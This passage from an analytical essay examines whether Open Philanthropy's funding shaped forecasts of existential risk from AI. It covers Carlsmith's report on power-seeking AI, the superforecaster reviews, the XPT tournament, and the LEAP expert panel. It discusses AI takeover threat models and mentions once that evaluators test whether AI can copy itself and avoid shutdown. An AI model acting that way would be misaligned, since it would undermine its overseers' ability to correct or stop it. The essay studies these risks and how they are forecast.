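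Reviewers with similar overall estimates often disagreed about the reasons. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both arrived at 2 per cent. Wallace gave the necessary systems only a 10 per cent chance of being possible by 2070, but thought a trillion-dollar disaster was 95 per cent likely if the first three premises held. The engineer gave 90 per cent and 10 per cent for the same two premises. The engineer expected people to learn from early, smaller failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots.

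Soares did not expect people to learn much from warning shots. He said the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a 10 trillion dollar warning, had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though few people had an interest in defending that research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had changed how societies treated nuclear technology as a whole.

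Thorstad's total was so low mostly because he gave the third premise 0.1 per cent and the fifth 0.5 per cent. He wanted a more positive argument for believing that AI systems would seek power at all. He remains unpersuaded, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) he examines the leading defences of the idea that agents with different goals will all seek power and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion.

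The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the total risk at 65 per cent. His probabilities for the six stages multiply to only 44 per cent, and he too raised the problem of multiplying them.

Open Philanthropy chose these reviewers, so they aren't a random sample of informed opinion. But a funder looking for confirmation would be unlikely to invite people who disagreed this much, or to publish an overall risk estimate 250,000 times lower than its own employee's.

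### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy then paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, for a review of Carlsmith's report. This is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy paying outsiders to check an alarming argument. FTX's Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy chose to take over the funding when FTX collapsed, as Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

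According to the updated version of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, 21 superforecasters took part, both AI experts and non-experts, which works out at $11,000 each. They answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the risk directly. They first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and change their forecasts, and other superforecasters added theirs. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

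| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
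| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives about a 10 per cent chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to the 13.5 per cent that Carlsmith's figures give. Someone who quotes only the 1 per cent as reassurance leaves out this one-in-ten chance of an enormous disaster.

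Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what happens after such a disaster. Carlsmith thought it had a 40 per cent chance of growing into a permanent loss of human power, and the superforecasters thought 5 per cent. The superforecasters were also far less sure that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, giving that a 40 per cent chance where Carlsmith gave it 95. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, on which forecasting skill is little help. Replacing their 40 per cent with his 95 would raise the product of their figures only from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, so the ethical question explains much less of the gap than the first disagreement does.

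Their overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for each stage, as critics of multiplying stages would predict. This is only suggestive evidence, because the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians for each stage, even if every member multiplies correctly.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about longer periods. They gave AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 per cent. Together these imply a 2.4 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200, so the 1 per cent estimate is reassuring partly because it only covers the years to 2070. The 40 per cent also seems inconsistent with the 80 per cent they gave for Carlsmith's powerful planning systems by the same date. The definitions differ, but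 Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to explain the gap.

The review changed Carlsmith's mind only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him somewhat less confident.

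Open Philanthropy was willing to pay $231,000 for a result that Carlsmith says he would probably have expected to be lower than his own estimate. The release included the individual forecasts and reviews, so readers could judge the disagreement for themselves. But Carlsmith largely kept his view, which limits what can be concluded from the funding. One reader complained under his post that the superforecasters' findings should be getting more attention.

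After consulting Good Judgment, Carlsmith also made two small changes to the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts. He averaged two sets of answers from one AI expert, and replaced several answers of 0.01 per cent from a non-expert whose written review seemed to him to support different answers. He disclosed both changes. The medians in the table come from the later round, so these changes don't explain why the medians are low.

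### Where 5 per cent falls

Carlsmith described his estimate as a "disturbingly substantive" risk that people alive today would see humanity permanently lose control. The estimate is low compared with Soares's 77 per cent and with Yudkowsky's view. It is about half the figure that Shah ascribed to Open Philanthropy, though Carlsmith raised his estimate above that figure within about a year of the report. But it is higher than most of the invited reviewers' totals and five times the superforecasters' estimate.

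Carlsmith's first estimate is therefore only modestly useful to defenders of Open Philanthropy, and he has since replaced it with a higher one. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent is a much better example of a low-risk finding, since it is well below the funder's view and both of Carlsmith's estimates.

That 1 per cent estimate also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's charge that the funder preferred reassurance. Open Philanthropy had paid well-regarded forecasters, who gave a lower estimate than Carlsmith's, but the employee who had led its work on the question declined to adopt it.

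## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and who paid for it

Open Philanthropy did not directly pay for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), although its defenders sometimes cite the tournament as a study that it funded and that then contradicted it. The superforecasters who took part did contradict it, putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. In their report, the organisers thank the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker within effective altruism. When Schukraft announced Open Philanthropy's prize for that report, he wrote that it had given no funding "specifically for the XPT". He needed to qualify this because Open Philanthropy gave the organisers money before and after the tournament and also supported the Long-Term Future Fund.

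### Who paid, and when

The tournament began as a proposal by Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania professor who wrote *Superforecasting*; Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago; and Pavel Atanasov, a decision psychologist. According to *July 2021*, a report on that month's grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund paid $200,000 of the $572,000 the three had asked for. A donor the fund did not name, possibly the Musk Foundation, paid the remaining $372,000.

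Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and wrote up the grant, had also worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, a 2023 post about separating the two organisations, Open Philanthropy employees worked for the fund as volunteers, and Bergal's supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of the charity that housed it. Bergal wrote that her views on the grant were her own and not her employer's, but an Open Philanthropy employee helped start the tournament. One hoped-for benefit of the separation was that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, so insiders evidently thought that dependence on one donor discouraged dissent.

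The fund also received money from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records a two-year award of $7.8 million, made in February 2022, for the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund to give away. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). But the fund made its tournament grant in 2021, before that award. Even if Open Philanthropy had provided 45 per cent of the $200,000, its share would be $90,000, about 16 per cent of the $572,000.

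Open Philanthropy's direct payments to the organisers came before and after the forecasting:

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund backs the tournament | $200,000 |
| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy pays Tetlock's team to plan a possible tournament | $275,000 |
| June to October 2022 | The tournament takes place | |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy funds the organisers' new Forecasting Research Institute | $6.3 million over three years |
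| 2023 | The institute publishes the results | |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy awards the institute a prize for them | $75,000 |

The planning grant is the hardest of these to classify. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes the grant as support for a detailed plan for "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament" about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events. That fits the XPT, which opened eight months later. But Tetlock and his colleagues already had backing for a tournament by then, and they may have been planning a larger one. Schukraft's statement would be true either way. Open Philanthropy later described the $6.3 million as following on from the planning work. It had also supported Tetlock before, giving $500,000 for his forecasting research and $1.55 million for a project on collaborative reasoning. Open Philanthropy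 had therefore funded the lead researcher for years, while other donors paid for this study.

### How the tournament worked

The organisers recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses those numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80. The experts specialised in particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or in existential risk generally. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and careers, and a third person helped settle disagreements. Only about 30 of the experts who answered the main AI questions specialised in AI.

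Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate groups, before the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the last stage, the teams read each other's summaries of the arguments and could change their forecasts again. They debated 59 questions, and forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

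The organisers could easily pay for accuracy on questions with answers due by 2030, but not on questions about 2100, and least of all on extinction, which would leave no one to pay. For these they used reciprocal scoring, a method Tetlock's team had described in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper funded by members of the charity Founders Pledge. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Someone who put a risk at 5 per cent but expected the superforecasters' median to be 0.5 per cent could enter both numbers honestly, because the score depended on the second. The theory is that a person who can predict the judgment of many careful people probably understands the question well.

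The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments. Their original plan was more one-sided, since it would have paid mixed teams for persuading the other team's experts to move towards the superforecasters' median.

In one documented case, the funders affected which questions participants answered. Hadshar notes that the organisers left catastrophic risk from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried that discussing it might help someone do harm (an information hazard). The organisers asked about it in a survey afterwards. Hadshar mentions no such restriction on the AI questions.

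### What participants expected from AI

These are the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the AI experts. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
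| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. One superforecaster initially put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 21.9 per cent, while the group's final forecast was one in a million.

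An AI takeover that left a billion people alive would not count as extinction under the tournament's definition, so the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Some of the teams' arguments also apply much more to extinction than to catastrophe. They argued, for example, that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

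The superforecasters still considered AI more likely to cause human extinction than any other danger the tournament covered. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074 per cent, about a fifth of their figure for AI, although they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ultimately put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The results therefore conflicted with Open Philanthropy's estimates of risk much more than with its decision to spend additional money on AI.

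The superforecasters' timelines depended heavily on the milestone. They gave "advanced AI" an even chance of existing by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In 2021, Karnofsky had given the same median date for transformative AI. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13 per cent, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or cause a comparably deep change. They gave 3.75 per cent to an economic version of transformative AI, in which world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 per cent. A defender of Open Philanthropy could use these answers to show either that superforecasters had ordinary timelines or that they had extremely long ones.

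Long timelines explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimates of risk. Among those who answered the later survey, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, rising to 1 per cent on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so the two groups would still have disagreed widely if both had expected AGI by then. The comparison is inexact because the question that assumed AGI asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1 per cent, so some of the increase may come from the wording.

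### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, although the organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring them together. On AI, the superforecasters became more sceptical as the discussions went on, so what little convergence occurred came from the experts.

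Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence supporting what they already think, especially when events will not prove them wrong for decades. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else would be about the long run.

Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled that a single initial forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. Feedback often came more than a week later, after the participant had forgotten the details, and teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. These complaints could explain why people learned little from each other, but not why the two groups disagreed so much to begin with.

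In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts. If the theory behind reciprocal scoring is right, these people's estimates deserve extra weight. But the experts' figure comes from five people. The superforecasters also did better than the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. They were no better at predicting experts.

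### The superforecasters and Cotra's report

The superforecasters' predictions about computing costs contradicted a detailed forecast by Cotra, a member of Open Philanthropy's own staff. They predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, about a twenty-ninth of what Cotra had projected for 2025. They also expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years from 2025, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's report. Over 25 years, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper at her rate and about 70 times cheaper at theirs.

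With the superforecasters' median answers, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of around 2090 instead of 2050. It also gives a probability of about 35 per cent by 2070, more than nine times the 3.75 per cent the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Different forecasts of computing prices and budgets therefore can't explain most of their disagreement with Cotra on that question. The superforecasters may have doubted that enough computing power would produce transformative AI at all, or that such AI would make the economy grow so fast.

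The discussions seem to have made the AI experts' forecasts of training costs worse. Their median for the most expensive training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million, much closer to the superforecasters' figure. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that by 2023, spending had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for 2024. The superforecasters and Cotra were also wrong about the price of computing, but Cotra was closer, and the latest estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90 per cent interval. On a set of AI benchmarks scored later, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and AI experts 24.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

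### Who took part and how the organisers asked

About 42 per cent of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This is the tournament's best evidence for Open Philanthropy's critics, because the group with closer ties to the movement gave the higher estimates of risk. One would expect this pattern if the movement and its donors selected worried people, but also if people who study existential risk tend both to become worried and to meet others who share the interest. The 42 per cent covers experts of every kind, so the share among AI specialists could be higher or lower. Comparing the forecasts of AI experts who had and had not attended a meetup would be a better test, but there were only about 30 AI experts, so the result would be imprecise.

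The fund that paid for part of the tournament may have contributed to this imbalance. Bergal thought the organisers knew a lot about forecasting but less about existential risk, so she asked Max Daniel, who chaired the sister fund, to introduce them to people in the existential risk community. The organisers also struggled to find experts willing to give up so much time. One superforecaster recalled meeting nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning.

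Of those who signed up, 51 per cent of experts and 19 per cent of superforecasters dropped out. Participants' own comments were mostly about the workload. One commenter under the institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, including that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting a third group from university departments that don't study existential risk.

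A separate survey of the public raises doubts about all the percentages. When the researchers asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for a percentage. A drop of that size would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million. People asked for a percentage may think mainly of numbers between 1 and 99, but the examples shown with each format may also have affected their answers.

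An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because many of the experts already had opinions on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect in the public survey was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' headline figure of 0.38 per cent (about 1 in 260) by a factor of ten, it would have been about 1 in 2,600. The same change would have reduced the AI experts' 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, which is below the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

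The results also depend on the choice of forecasters. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, barring an earlier catastrophe. The median on Metaculus for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9 per cent, five times the superforecasters' figure. Samotsvety's estimate is only loosely comparable with the superforecasters' because a takeover needn't kill everyone, but not all skilled forecasters consider the risk tiny.

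### What the payments say about bias

Other donors had paid for the tournament, and the participants had finished forecasting before Open Philanthropy made its $6.3 million grant. Little of Open Philanthropy's money could have affected the low forecasts, so they are weak evidence about whether its grants distort results. The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report is a better test because Open Philanthropy paid for it directly. Yudkowsky's suggestion that the superforecasters sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear also looks less likely, because Open Philanthropy was not paying for the tournament and the scoring system rewarded them for predicting one another.

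The institute's decision to publish is better evidence. By the time the results came out in 2023, Open Philanthropy had committed an average of $2.1 million a year to the institute. The institute put the gap between superforecasters and experts near the top of its announcement, and added that the people best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. It could not easily have hidden the result, since 169 people had taken part and many of them knew roughly what their teams had forecast. But an institute worried about its next grant could have given the low figures much less prominence and emphasised the experts' 3 per cent, or the finding that both groups would give AI the largest share of any extra money.

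Bergal's reason for backing the tournament is also evidence against a plan to manufacture alarm. She hoped Tetlock's reputation would make its forecasts more credible to outsiders than the best existing ones, which she guessed were those in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at 10 per cent. Someone who wanted only to spread that estimate would have taken a considerable risk by asking dozens of superforecasters for their own, and their figure turned out to be far lower. Bergal may have expected a higher figure, and she was acting for a fund that was formally separate from her employer, but neither she nor Open Philanthropy controlled what the superforecasters would conclude.

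## Later forecasting studies and how the low forecasts held up

After the tournament, Open Philanthropy paid the Forecasting Research Institute directly for several studies of AI, so their results are better evidence than the tournament's of how its money affects research. It gave $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. It also gave $1.07 million over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI, for a panel of AI experts who make regular forecasts. The largest sum came in February 2025, when it recommended two grants worth $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025).

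That comes to $3.36 million a year, 60 per cent more than the institute's 2022 grant provided. By then the institute had published the superforecasters' low estimates of risk and a second study in which a group of sceptics gave even lower estimates. The funder may have had many reasons to renew the grant, but it clearly didn't punish the institute for either study.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

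The second study, the disagreement project, ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who thought that AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this a serious possibility. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried participants were all experts, referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community.

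The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, it excludes a permanent AI takeover in which billions of people stay alive and productive.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of that fall was due to persuasion. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

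The two sides still disagreed even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

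That sounds surprisingly small, but a forecast already takes into account what might happen next. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks some warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate goes up to 3.37 per cent, and if not, it goes down to 0.41 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

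$$0.2 \times 3.37 + 0.8 \times 0.41 \approx 1.0$$

so the sceptic expects no change overall. Even after the more alarming answer, the sceptic would still be far below 20 per cent. At least half of the participants in each group had a question at least roughly this informative for them.

The two sides were closer on some long-run forecasts than on their headline figures. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields (the sceptics' median was 90 per cent and the worried group's 88). They also gave similar odds, 30 and 40 per cent respectively, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally assumed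 that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Several still found their own low numbers worrying, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The organisers chose the sceptics for being sceptical, so their forecast was almost certain to be low, and it would be a mistake to cite the 0.12 per cent as a low-risk finding that Open Philanthropy's money produced. The people who gave the 20 per cent were likewise chosen for their views, and the funder's own staff helped to find them. A reader who sees "experts" at 20 per cent and "superforecasters" at 0.12 may conclude that AI experts in general are alarmed, although those in the tournament had put the chance of extinction at only 3 per cent. To its credit, the funder paid for a study that gave the sceptics' reasons as much room as those of the people it had referred.

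One reader of the study also disliked its focus on extinction. This reader otherwise gave estimates close to the worried group's, but considered extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its researchers compared these with what participants had forecast in 2022. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The probabilities they had given to what actually happened come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

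| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

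The superforecasters' Olympiad figure lies between the 1 per cent that Yudkowsky remembered and the commenter's correction to at least 5.

The four results are far from independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved, and someone who misjudged that in 2022 would have got all four wrong. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of 65, the product of the ratios in the last column. At the other extreme, they would count as a single result, which would favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

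On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite error and expected faster progress than occurred. The experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

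Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

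The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, the idea that people who forecast well in the short run should also be better judges of the distant future. It also doesn't support the view that the most accurate forecasters were more worried. A correlation using only the AI questions would be more relevant, though it would depend on a handful of results that all rose together.

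### Why missing the progress doesn't refute the low risk

Critics of the superforecasters often treat their errors about AI's abilities as proof that their estimates of extinction are too low. The inference needs another step. For AI to kill everyone by 2100, powerful AI has to exist by then and it then has to cause extinction. The sceptics in the disagreement project already gave the first of these a 90 per cent chance. If no existential catastrophe could come from weaker AI, their 0.12 per cent implies that powerful AI, once it existed, would cause one by 2100 with a probability of

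$$0.0012 \div 0.90 \approx 0.13\%$$

If powerful AI were certain to arrive, these forecasters' estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent. Their estimate was low mainly because they doubted that AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, thought that killing everyone would remain hard, and expected society to react to danger. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics ten years earlier than forecast doesn't contradict any of these beliefs.

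The arrival date of powerful AI still affects the risk indirectly. An early arrival gives governments and companies less time to prepare and leaves more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. The sceptics' forecasts also assumed slow progress, with a median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans. They gave a 30 per cent chance to a very bad outcome within a thousand years but expected most of the danger to come after this century. If AI is developing several times faster than they assumed, some of that later danger should be counted before 2100. Counting a tenth of the 30 per cent there would give 3 per cent, which is 25 times their estimate of extinction risk by 2100, although the 30 per cent also covered outcomes short of extinction. The missed forecasts of AI progress are therefore a good reason for sceptics to reconsider their estimate, though they don't show what the new one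 should be.

Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which forecasts were better. The tournament superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent, and the AI experts put it at 0.35 per cent. If 2030 passes without one, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003 (0.9999 ÷ 0.9965). For 2100, the sceptics' forecast was 0.12 per cent and the worried group's was 20 per cent, so if humanity reaches that year safely, the result will favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25.

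More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

### The expert panel

Open Philanthropy's $1.07 million helped to create the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of the leading AI companies, a much broader group than the 30 or so AI specialists in the tournament.

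In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported on the first three rounds of questions. The great majority of forecasts predicted much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who warned that superintelligence was imminent. For example, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, found by its AI agents.

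One question in that report drew deserved criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of that year, as the best match to reality. The average expert answered 23 per cent for the rapid scenario. The institute presented this as a 23 per cent chance that the scenario would come true, but a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would give the same answer if they expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The best match of the three also doesn't have to be a good match, and one critic thought that even the slow scenario assumed an extreme amount of progress. After readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised these points, the institute corrected the wording to say that experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the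 rapid scenario.

Wave 8, in April and May 2026, asked respondents directly for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the date if that happened. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a date of 2047.

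Those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. In that case, the experts gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8, the chance that AGI arrives this century, gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, if the medians can be combined this way.

LEAP's timeline is long for 2026, about two decades later than Ord's median for transformative AI. A few months later, Open Philanthropy's successor wrote that people with short timelines looked increasingly correct. LEAP is one of the clearest cases of the funder paying for a result that conflicts with its own view. The funder is also paying for the panel to repeat the exercise, and the conflict may shrink. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance of arriving by 2070.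 LEAP's superforecasters gave it 40 per cent by 2047, though for a definition that leaves out physical work. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts also raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

### What the panel thinks could go wrong

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives two versions of the question, which assume different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' estimates with no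 assumption about speed, alongside forecasts from four leading AI models.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AI models, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5 per cent for 2100 is less than half of the 12 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for the same kind of event. AI improved greatly in between, which one would expect to raise the figure. The likely reason for the drop is that LEAP surveys different experts. The tournament required months of work on existential risk and attracted many people with ties to effective altruism, whereas LEAP surveys prominent people from several professions. The lower figure supports the critics' suspicion that the tournament's experts were unusually worried. But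 Open Philanthropy paid for LEAP's broader group, which counts against the idea that it selects worried experts whenever it can.

It is less clear how far the panel disagrees with the funder about danger. The experts' figure doubles to 10 per cent if progress is rapid, as Coefficient Giving expects. Part of the disagreement could therefore be about how fast AI will develop rather than how dangerous it would be.

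The experts and superforecasters were much more worried about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public's median was 35 per cent. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had also been more worried about smaller disasters than about larger ones.

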